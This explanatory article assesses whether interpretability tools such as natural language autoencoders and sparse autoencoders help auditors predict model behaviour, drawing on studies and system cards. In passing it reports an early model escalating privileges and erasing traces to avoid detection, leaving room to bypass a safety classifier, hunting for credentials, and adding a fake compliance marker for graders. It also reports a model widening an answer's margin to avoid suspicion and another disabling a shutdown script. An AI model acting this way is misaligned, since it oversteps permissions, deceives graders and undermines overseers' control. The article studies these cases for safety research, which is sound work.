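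NLA descriptions almost never said that the edited feature caused the behaviour. For each of 479 true claims, a judge model looked for any description that did. It found such a description for three claims, or 0.6%. Reading the descriptions of every token, instead of only those the agent had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

The judge found weaker clues more often, with at least one for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. These clues mostly repeated what the transcript already showed, and adding them to the transcript-only predictions raised the AUC by only 0.001.

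Some outputs did improve individual predictions. For randomNum, an NLA description stated that the model was probably generating an integer "between min and max", which pointed to the misleading names. Other outputs made predictions worse. In one conversation, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up "xqc", a channel name it had copied from an unrelated tool's default setting. The NLA descriptions mentioned examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, the predictor had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

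The tools also tended to push Opus 4.8 towards predicting that an edit would have no effect. With the NLA, its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that made no difference, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did. The two changes nearly cancel in the overall score, but an auditor would have missed more of the real causes.

A test by other researchers supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-8B is given 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marks the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen gets the last question wrong, the researchers remove the square to see whether Qwen's answer changes. A judge then tries to tell from an NLA description whether the square influenced Qwen. Several changes to the NLA, such as letting it read many layers at once,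 improved most of the researchers' other scores but not the score on this test. Training beyond the first 100 steps didn't improve it either.

Karvonen's team suggests that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise, and cites the CHIVE results in support. The team also leaves open the possibility that the information is there but current tools don't extract it, or that finding it requires tracing the model's computation through its weights.

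### How Anthropic uses these tools

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic uses interpretability in its cards to investigate questions that nobody can check directly, such as whether a model recognised a test without mentioning it. According to *Would this change your answer?*, Anthropic did this in the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), usually with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

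Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes an early version of the model that lacked permission to edit certain files. The model found a way to run code with higher privileges through a configuration file, and wrote the code to erase itself afterwards. A comment in the code gave an innocent reason for this. The NLA's description was "cleanup to avoid detection", and SAE latents related to concealment and strategic manipulation were active.

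In another case, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script. The model agreed with the classifier, then left a place in the script where the user could add the setting later. Latents for evasion and secrecy were active, but one NLA description read "the task legitimately requires this exact pattern". Anthropic concluded that the model represented what it was doing as bypassing a check, but not as wrong.

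Anthropic's May 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a much larger search. Anthropic took tens of thousands of episodes from the model's training, ran an NLA on 50 random tokens in each, and had a Claude-based classifier look for reasoning about a grader. In about 5% of episodes, the classifier found such reasoning even though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

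A classifier that wrongly flags only one description in 1,000 could produce a figure of this size, because it would flag about 5% of episodes if errors are independent and one flagged description is enough to flag an episode. Anthropic had some evidence from earlier experiments that the NLA's descriptions were not simply made up, but it didn't trust the method to give precise rates. It also thought that 5% could be too low, because the NLA was applied to so few tokens.

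The Mythos Preview card includes a control that helps with this problem. In simulated audits, the NLA and the model's own words together indicated awareness of being tested in 7.6% of the model's turns. In 465 real coding sessions, the NLA indicated it in seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. Anthropic cautions that false alarms might be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

Anthropic also uses SAEs to decide which training transcripts to read. For both models, it flagged transcripts in which latents for concepts such as deception were unusually active, and staff reviewed the most worrying ones. The CHIVE results provide little evidence about this use, because a reader can often tell from a flagged transcript whether the model misbehaved.

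### The case for continuing to use them

Three of the four CHIVE researchers work at Anthropic, and the fourth was in its fellowship programme. In a blog post also called *Would this change your answer?*, they argue that their results neither validate nor invalidate the use of these tools in system cards.

The team argues, in part, that CHIVE's behaviours are simpler than those a system card might examine. Most are coding mistakes or odd choices in a story, while a system card might examine why a model wrote code to fool a grader. A model may represent more sophisticated behaviour more distinctly, which would make it easier to read from activations. This is possible, but no result here shows it, and the team concedes that failing on simple, checkable causes is not encouraging for harder ones.

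System cards also often make claims about what a model believed or knew, which CHIVE doesn't test. Detecting a concept such as concealment can be useful even if nobody knows how it affected the model's behaviour. But the readings are often taken after the model has acted, and a representation of past deception may be very different from an intention to deceive.

The team acknowledges that these claims often imply a cause that nobody has tested. Its example is the interpretation that a model saw bypassing a permission as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission if it had thought doing so was wrong. The team advises treating causal claims based on tool outputs as suggestive evidence only.

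Claims about belief are hard to test even in a controlled setting. The researchers who ran the black-square experiment also gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken. They kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it, then checked whether NLA descriptions of the invented passage suggested that Qwen knew it was false. Some did, with phrases such as "mock license records". But the scores varied so much between training runs that *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* doesn't use them to compare NLAs.

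The blog post's third argument is that investigators can focus on unusually specific or surprising outputs, which may be more informative than the average output in CHIVE. But the descriptions of famous streamers were also specific, and they misled the predictor. Researchers could test this by rating each output's specificity before seeing the experiment's result, then measuring uplift on only the most specific outputs.

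Others defend the tools as a source of hypotheses, which investigators can check by other means. The CHIVE researchers examined four cases in which NLAs had suggested a cause for a model's behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. The researchers described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause, and asked for five guesses. For every behaviour and both models, the NLA's hypothesis was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. Still, a tool adds little as a source of hypotheses if a language model can produce the same ones from a short description. The harder part is then choosing between the hypotheses, which is what CHIVE tests.

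### What a system card could add

In one case from the Mythos Preview card, the model had to complete a task without macros. It used them anyway and put an unused variable, No_macro_used=True, at the top of its script. NLA descriptions labelled the variable a "compliance marker" for possible checkers, although the model had written nothing about a grader. Anthropic notes that it didn't test whether this hidden awareness of a grader affected what the model wrote.

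Anthropic could test that explanation by returning to the point just before the model wrote the script, adding a sentence saying that no automatic check would follow, and collecting 30 new scripts. The explanation would have much better support if the false marker usually disappeared, but remained when an irrelevant sentence of similar length was added instead. The test would be imperfect, because any mention of checks might make the model more likely to consider them. The CHIVE paper also warns that isolating a suspected cause is often difficult.

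When editing the prompt isn't enough, researchers can change the model's activations. Anthropic steered Opus 4.8 away from three directions associated with awareness of being tested, and the model misbehaved more often in simulated audits. Steering away from unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, also increased misbehaviour, though by less. Without those controls, Anthropic would have overstated the effect of test awareness. Anthropic also reports that the steering made the model's output worse, which makes the result harder to interpret.

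Interventions can also show that a latent's label is a poor guide to its effect. An early version of Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given, while a latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Strengthening this latent usually made the model stop and refuse to continue, although the label suggests it would make the search more likely. Weakening the latent also reduced the search, but the model then continued its task by ordinary means.

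Comparing investigators who have the tool with investigators who have only the transcript would measure how much the tool helps. In the case of the false marker, an investigator with only the transcript might suspect an attempt to fool a checker from the variable's name alone. According to the blog post on *Would this change your answer?*, most case studies in system cards lack such a comparison, but a tool can still be useful when it only confirms what the transcript suggests.

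In another Mythos Preview case, the comparison would probably show little uplift. The model accidentally saw the answer to its task in records it was not supposed to read. It submitted that answer and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion. The NLA descriptions mentioned avoiding suspicion, but the model had already written that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". A case in which Opus 4.8 described an image that nobody had attached is more promising. The model's written reasoning never mentioned that the image was missing, but a latent labelled "missing attachment" was active. A reader of the transcript could see that the description was invented, but not whether the model had registered that the image was missing.

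The investigators in such a comparison should not all be versions of the same model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, points out that the card's evaluators come largely from the Claude family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. For example, in the search for hidden reasoning about graders, a Claude-based classifier judged descriptions of Claude's own activations. Running another developer's classifier on the same descriptions would show how much the 5% figure depends on the choice of classifier.

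## Measuring whether a benchmark predicts usefulness

Experiments like CHIVE and investigations like AuditBench's take too much work to repeat for every change to a tool, so developers will keep choosing between designs by using scores that take less work to produce. This is reasonable only if tools with better scores are usually more useful. Researchers can check by scoring many methods, or many versions of one method, on the benchmark, measuring how well each does on the real task, and correlating the two sets of results. A high correlation means the benchmark has predictive validity for that task. Few teams have tried this with interpretability methods, and most comparisons include too few methods to show whether a benchmark predicts usefulness.

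### How much data a correlation needs

Suppose a researcher gives 10 methods a label score, measures their uplift in audits, and finds a correlation of $r = 0.5$. To get a 95% interval, the researcher converts $r$ to a quantity with a roughly normal error:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}.$$

Here $z$ is 0.55 and the standard error is $1/\sqrt{7} = 0.38$, so the interval for $z$ runs from −0.19 to 1.29. Converting back gives a correlation between about −0.2 and 0.9.

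If both scores are normally distributed, the one of two methods with the better label score is also the more useful with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$. That is 67% for a correlation of 0.5, but it ranges from 44%, slightly worse than a coin toss, at the bottom of the interval to 83% at the top. With a correlation of 0.5, the researcher would need 16 methods for the interval to exclude zero and about 250 to narrow it to between 0.4 and 0.6.

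The calculation also assumes that the methods are independent, and ten SAEs that differ only in sparsity are not. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested whether four commonsense benchmarks predict language models' performance on eight other tasks, such as reasoning about a person's false beliefs. The 23 models came from only six families, so they were not independent either. The paper therefore fitted a prediction on five families and tested it on the sixth. A similar check for interpretability would fit the prediction on SAEs and probes, then test it on activation oracles.

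A third factor can also produce a correlation. Large language models do well on most tests, so two unrelated tests will appear to predict each other. Gevers and Daelemans removed the part of each score that they could predict from model size, model family and three unrelated benchmarks, then correlated what was left. With a single confounder $c$, the remaining correlation is

$$r_{xy\cdot c} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xc}\,r_{yc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xc}^2)(1-r_{yc}^2)}}.$$

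If scores on a benchmark and a task correlate at 0.5, but both correlate at 0.7 with model size, their correlation after controlling for size is only about 0.02. For sparse autoencoders, the confounder might be sparsity or the amount of training.

Researchers who test many correlations will find some by luck. Wang and colleagues, who checked how closely planted models resemble real ones, ran 16 tests on the Lottery models and corrected for multiple comparisons. Without a correction, 16 independent tests at the 5% level have a 56% chance of producing at least one false positive.

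Gevers and Daelemans found that the commonsense benchmarks consistently predicted only a few of the eight tasks. They also tried four versions that other researchers had repaired by filtering out bad questions or by paraphrasing, and these predicted the tasks no better than the originals. The repairs to label scores described earlier could likewise fail to make those scores better predictors of usefulness. Cutting texts at random points makes a label score a better measure of the labels, but researchers still have to check whether better labels help an auditor.

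### Heat maps and the people who use them

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people without special training to judge an image classifier's answers. Each person saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Most also saw one of these explanations:

- a heat map from GradCAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that most raise the score of the predicted class;
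- a heat map from a separate program that finds the most prominent object and ignores the classifier;
- three nearest neighbours, the training images of the predicted class that the classifier represents most similarly to the photograph.

These are the average accuracies, in per cent:

| Explanation | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| GradCAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
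| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Object finder | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the nearest neighbours helped most, and GradCAM did about as well as a program that doesn't use the classifier. On dog breeds, the nearest neighbours and Extremal Perturbation made participants less accurate. The neighbours often showed a breed almost identical to the right one, and few participants could tell the two apart.

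These results depend on the mix of photographs. The classifier was right about only a third of them, and the researchers had altered another third to fool it. When they left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest to match how often each kind occurs in the original datasets, the nearest neighbours gave the best results on dog breeds too. Explanations other than the object finder also generally made people more willing to accept the classifier's label, which raises accuracy when most labels are right. An auditor is looking for the wrong labels, so a tool that makes people more trusting could do well in such a study and still harm an audit.

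Nguyen and colleagues then tested three automatic scores that each measure how well a heat map matches a box people drew around the object. The scores' correlations with people's accuracy were 0.15 to 0.22 for GradCAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for GradCAM on the dog dataset and Extremal Perturbation on both datasets.

These correlations were computed across 150 photographs, not across methods. They show that people did little better on photographs where the heat map fitted the box, but they can't show whether the scores would pick the better of two methods. Noise also lowers the correlations, because as few as two people judged each photograph with each explanation. If true accuracy averaged 75% and varied between photographs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the measured correlation with two answers per photograph would be only about 60% of the true one. A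 measured correlation of 0.22 would then correspond to a true one of about 0.37, which is still weak. The noise in many SAEBench metrics would lower correlations in the same way.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) compared interpretability methods by testing, with 1,150 participants, whether heat maps taught people to predict a classifier's decisions. In each of three rounds, a participant studied five images with the classifier's decisions and heat maps, then predicted its decisions on seven new images without heat maps, which could have given away the answer. The usefulness score is the accuracy of people trained with the maps divided by the accuracy of people trained without them, combined over the three rounds.

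One classifier had to tell huskies from wolves, which it did using the background. Another had to distinguish two families of leaves, and a third had to distinguish two species of fox, which it often confused.

| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
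| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Maps that ignore the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Colin and colleagues compared these results with the deletion score, which researchers most often used to measure the faithfulness of heat maps. They found no sign that more faithful methods were more useful, and the relationship may even have been slightly negative. Some of the least useful methods on the first two tasks had some of the best deletion scores.

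The study gives no reason to rely on a deletion score, but six methods are too few to show that the score is worthless. If six methods give a correlation of exactly zero, the 95% interval runs from −0.81 to 0.81. Combining the tasks gives 18 data points, but the same six methods appear three times, and none of them helped with the foxes.

The table also shows that a method's usefulness on one task is a poor predictor of its usefulness on another. The plain gradient tied for last on huskies and wolves but tied for first on leaves. Across the six methods, the correlation between those two columns is only 0.18. If usefulness on two tasks is uncorrelated, no benchmark can have a correlation above 0.71 with both, so anyone who claims that a benchmark predicts usefulness has to name the task.

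Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image a classifier uses, but not which features of those parts matter. Knowing that it uses the ears doesn't help if both species have similar ears. To test this, they measured the similarity between the highlighted regions of the two classes, and found that heat maps were less useful when it was higher. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three pairs of classes.

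### SAE labels and steering

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison and covers 90 SAEs, with five designs trained at six levels of sparsity on each of three language models. It uses SAEBench's label score to rate each SAE, then AxBench's steering score to measure how well 100 of the SAE's latents steer the model towards their labelled concepts.

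Kendall's $\tau$ between the two scores was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This is the share of SAE pairs that both scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Leaving aside ties, the SAE with the better label score was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs.

The overall figure mixes SAEs with very different sparsity. Grouping them by the approximate number of active latents per token gives a less consistent picture:

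| Active latents | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau$ | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

Only the first of these is clearly different from zero. The average is 0.17, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.36. Each group also mixes SAEs from three language models, while an auditor usually has one model to examine. For one model at one sparsity level, there were only five SAEs to compare.

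The design of the experiment may partly explain even the modest overall agreement. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested each SAE on concepts taken from its own labels. A wrong label lowers both scores, because it fails to predict when the latent is active and steering with the latent fails to produce the labelled concept. The agreement might be weaker for concepts an auditor chose independently.

The team also developed a method for steering that selects the latents that most change how concentrated the model's next-token predictions are. This method roughly doubled the average steering score on all three models, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40. The label score's correlation with the improvement was −0.07, which the team interpreted as a widening gap between interpretability and usefulness.

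But the improvement was a percentage, which can be large because an SAE started with a low score. If one SAE goes from 0.20 to 0.36 and another from 0.10 to 0.20, the second improves by a larger percentage (100% versus 80%), but the first still steers better. To find out whether labels predict steering after selection, the team would need to correlate the label score with the final steering score.

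### When reconstruction improves and usefulness doesn't

Researchers can also follow one method through its training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Marco Bazzani and Dan Mossing trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B using four recipes and three random seeds per recipe. They followed the 12 runs for 500 training steps.

All their evaluations improved dramatically in the first 100 steps. Reconstruction kept improving after that, but the other results went in different directions:

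| What the description should reveal | After step 100 |
|---|---|
| The secret word in the Taboo game | mostly kept improving |
| A concept added to the activations by steering | mostly kept improving |
| The age group of a blog's author | little change |
| Whether a misleading hint changed the model's answer | little change |
| When a passage of prose was written, between 1700 and 1920 | declined |
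| How the model solved a maths problem without writing out its working | declined |

Reconstruction appeared to predict all six kinds of usefulness through step 100, but over the next 400 steps, better reconstruction went with worse results on two of them. A score may distinguish a bad tool from a decent one without helping a developer choose between two decent ones. Chanin saw a similar pattern in SAEBench's metrics.

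Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why useful information might not appear in the descriptions.

The activations may not contain the relevant information. This could explain the results for misleading hints, and it would fit the lack of uplift in the CHIVE experiments. It could also explain the results for authors' ages. Claude Opus 4.8 was much worse at inferring age from the text than at inferring the period or the author's native language, so there may be little information about age to find.

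The activations may contain the information, but the training may not reward reporting it. This fits the historical period and the maths problems, where descriptions from step 100 included information that later ones left out. The verbalizer may have replaced it with details that reduce the reconstruction error more. Copying the input is one way to reduce that error. When the researchers gave an NLA the activations of 12 consecutive tokens, its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of text, with no description, explained 64% of the variance in the activations, compared with about 80% for this NLA. An auditor learns nothing from quotes of text already in the transcript, but the copying didn't seem to do much harm in the other evaluations.

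Finally, the NLA may not yet have learned to report information that its training rewards. The scores for secret words and added concepts were still rising late in training, so better or longer training might raise them further.

These explanations call for different responses. More training could help in the last case, but could make things worse if the reward favours other details. If the information isn't in the activations, neither more training nor a new reward will help.

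When the researchers rewarded accurate claims throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims, but apparently by becoming vaguer. For example, one text announced an event for students of Korean, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola, while the NLA trained with the reward described an academic event, probably at a university. The researchers got better results when they added the reward only for a short final phase of training, which improved accuracy and made the descriptions only slightly vaguer.

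A good description helps some readers more than others. Qwen3-8B was nearly always better at identifying an author's age group, native language or period from NLA descriptions than from the text. But Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen with only the text, so an auditor with access to Opus would gain less from the NLA.

### Should near-term tasks be the yardstick?

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability methods should have to be useful on today's tasks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) argues that they should. The company's interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving SAEs and judged its progress by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The team now thinks this focus slowed it down, because nobody could say what a somewhat lower error would let them do with an SAE. It learned more from testing SAE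 probes on tasks such as detecting harmful requests.

The team advises researchers to start from a long-term aim, such as finding hidden goals in future AI systems, and then pick a task they can measure now, such as having investigators extract a planted goal. A task is suitable if success at it would convince the researcher that they had made progress toward the long-term aim. The team also advises trying the simplest methods first.

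In one of the team's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems and sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The team read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused the model. When they rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

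Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because the model recognised that they were tests. When the team steered it away from recognising them, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The team considers this a success for simple methods, but warns that such a vector could contain concepts related to misalignment and so might cause the behaviour it seems to reveal.

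Google DeepMind credits Stephen Casper, among others, with making similar arguments earlier. Casper's trojan benchmark followed the same principle.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao defends the older goal of fully understanding neural networks. Gao compares task-driven research to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can take many experiments and leave a misleading picture, whereas a proper debugger can show at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones. A developer who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working.

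Gao still sees a role for measurement. One proposed test replaces a model's activations with ones simulated from their explanations and checks whether the model still performs as well. This is much stricter than a label score, and Gao reports that every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests of this kind. Researchers therefore use weaker tests and try to make them stricter over time. As evidence of progress, Gao cites a 2022 circuit with more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. A newer approach explains behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models that researchers trained from scratch to be easier to interpret.

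One commenter replied that full understanding is impossible because a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might invalidate the explanation. If Gao would settle for merely more reliable explanations, the commenter saw little difference between Gao's approach and the pragmatic one. Another commenter supported Gao, arguing that if developers use a tool's readings to decide which models to keep, they may end up selecting models whose problems the tool doesn't detect. This commenter thought a deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause instead.

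Others worry that early task scores will steer researchers away from important work. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Yogesh's *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* acknowledges the appeal of the pragmatic approach but argues that it makes interpretability compete with simpler black-box methods by those methods' standards. Researchers then keep the methods that beat those baselines, whether or not they have taught anyone how the model works. Google DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may produce some of the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to pursue it, but the team thinks too many researchers already choose such work because they enjoy it.

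The team also acknowledges that tasks can mislead. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss a model that plans its deception more carefully. The NLA results show a similar risk. A developer who judged NLAs only by the Taboo game would have kept training and lost information about historical periods. Using several tasks and keeping some out of development reduces this risk.

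An auditor choosing a tool this year should go by task results, because an audit is itself a task. Task results are weaker evidence about which research will prove useful in ten years, and a method that fails in audits today may still lead to a better one. Researchers could test Gao's claim that understanding carries over to new systems by recording how well each method works on today's models, then repeating the tests on models with new designs without retuning the methods. If Gao is right, methods based on a detailed understanding should lose less of their performance than methods tuned to a task.

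### A checklist for claimed results

Lee and colleagues argue that an interpretability claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. These questions apply the same standard to a claim that a method works:

1. Does the output change when someone randomises the model's weights?
2. Does a procedure that ignores the explanation get a clearly worse score?
3. Does the result hold up with new random seeds and retrained versions of the tool?
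4. Does the method answer the question that the auditor is asking?
5. Does it beat simple alternatives that had the same data and as much tuning?
6. Do investigators reach more correct conclusions with it than without it?
7. How often does it lead them to report a fault in a model that has none?
8. Does it find the same behaviour when researchers plant it in different ways?
9. Does it help anyone predict how the model will respond to edited versions of real prompts?
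10. Across enough independent methods, do better benchmark scores go with better results on this task?
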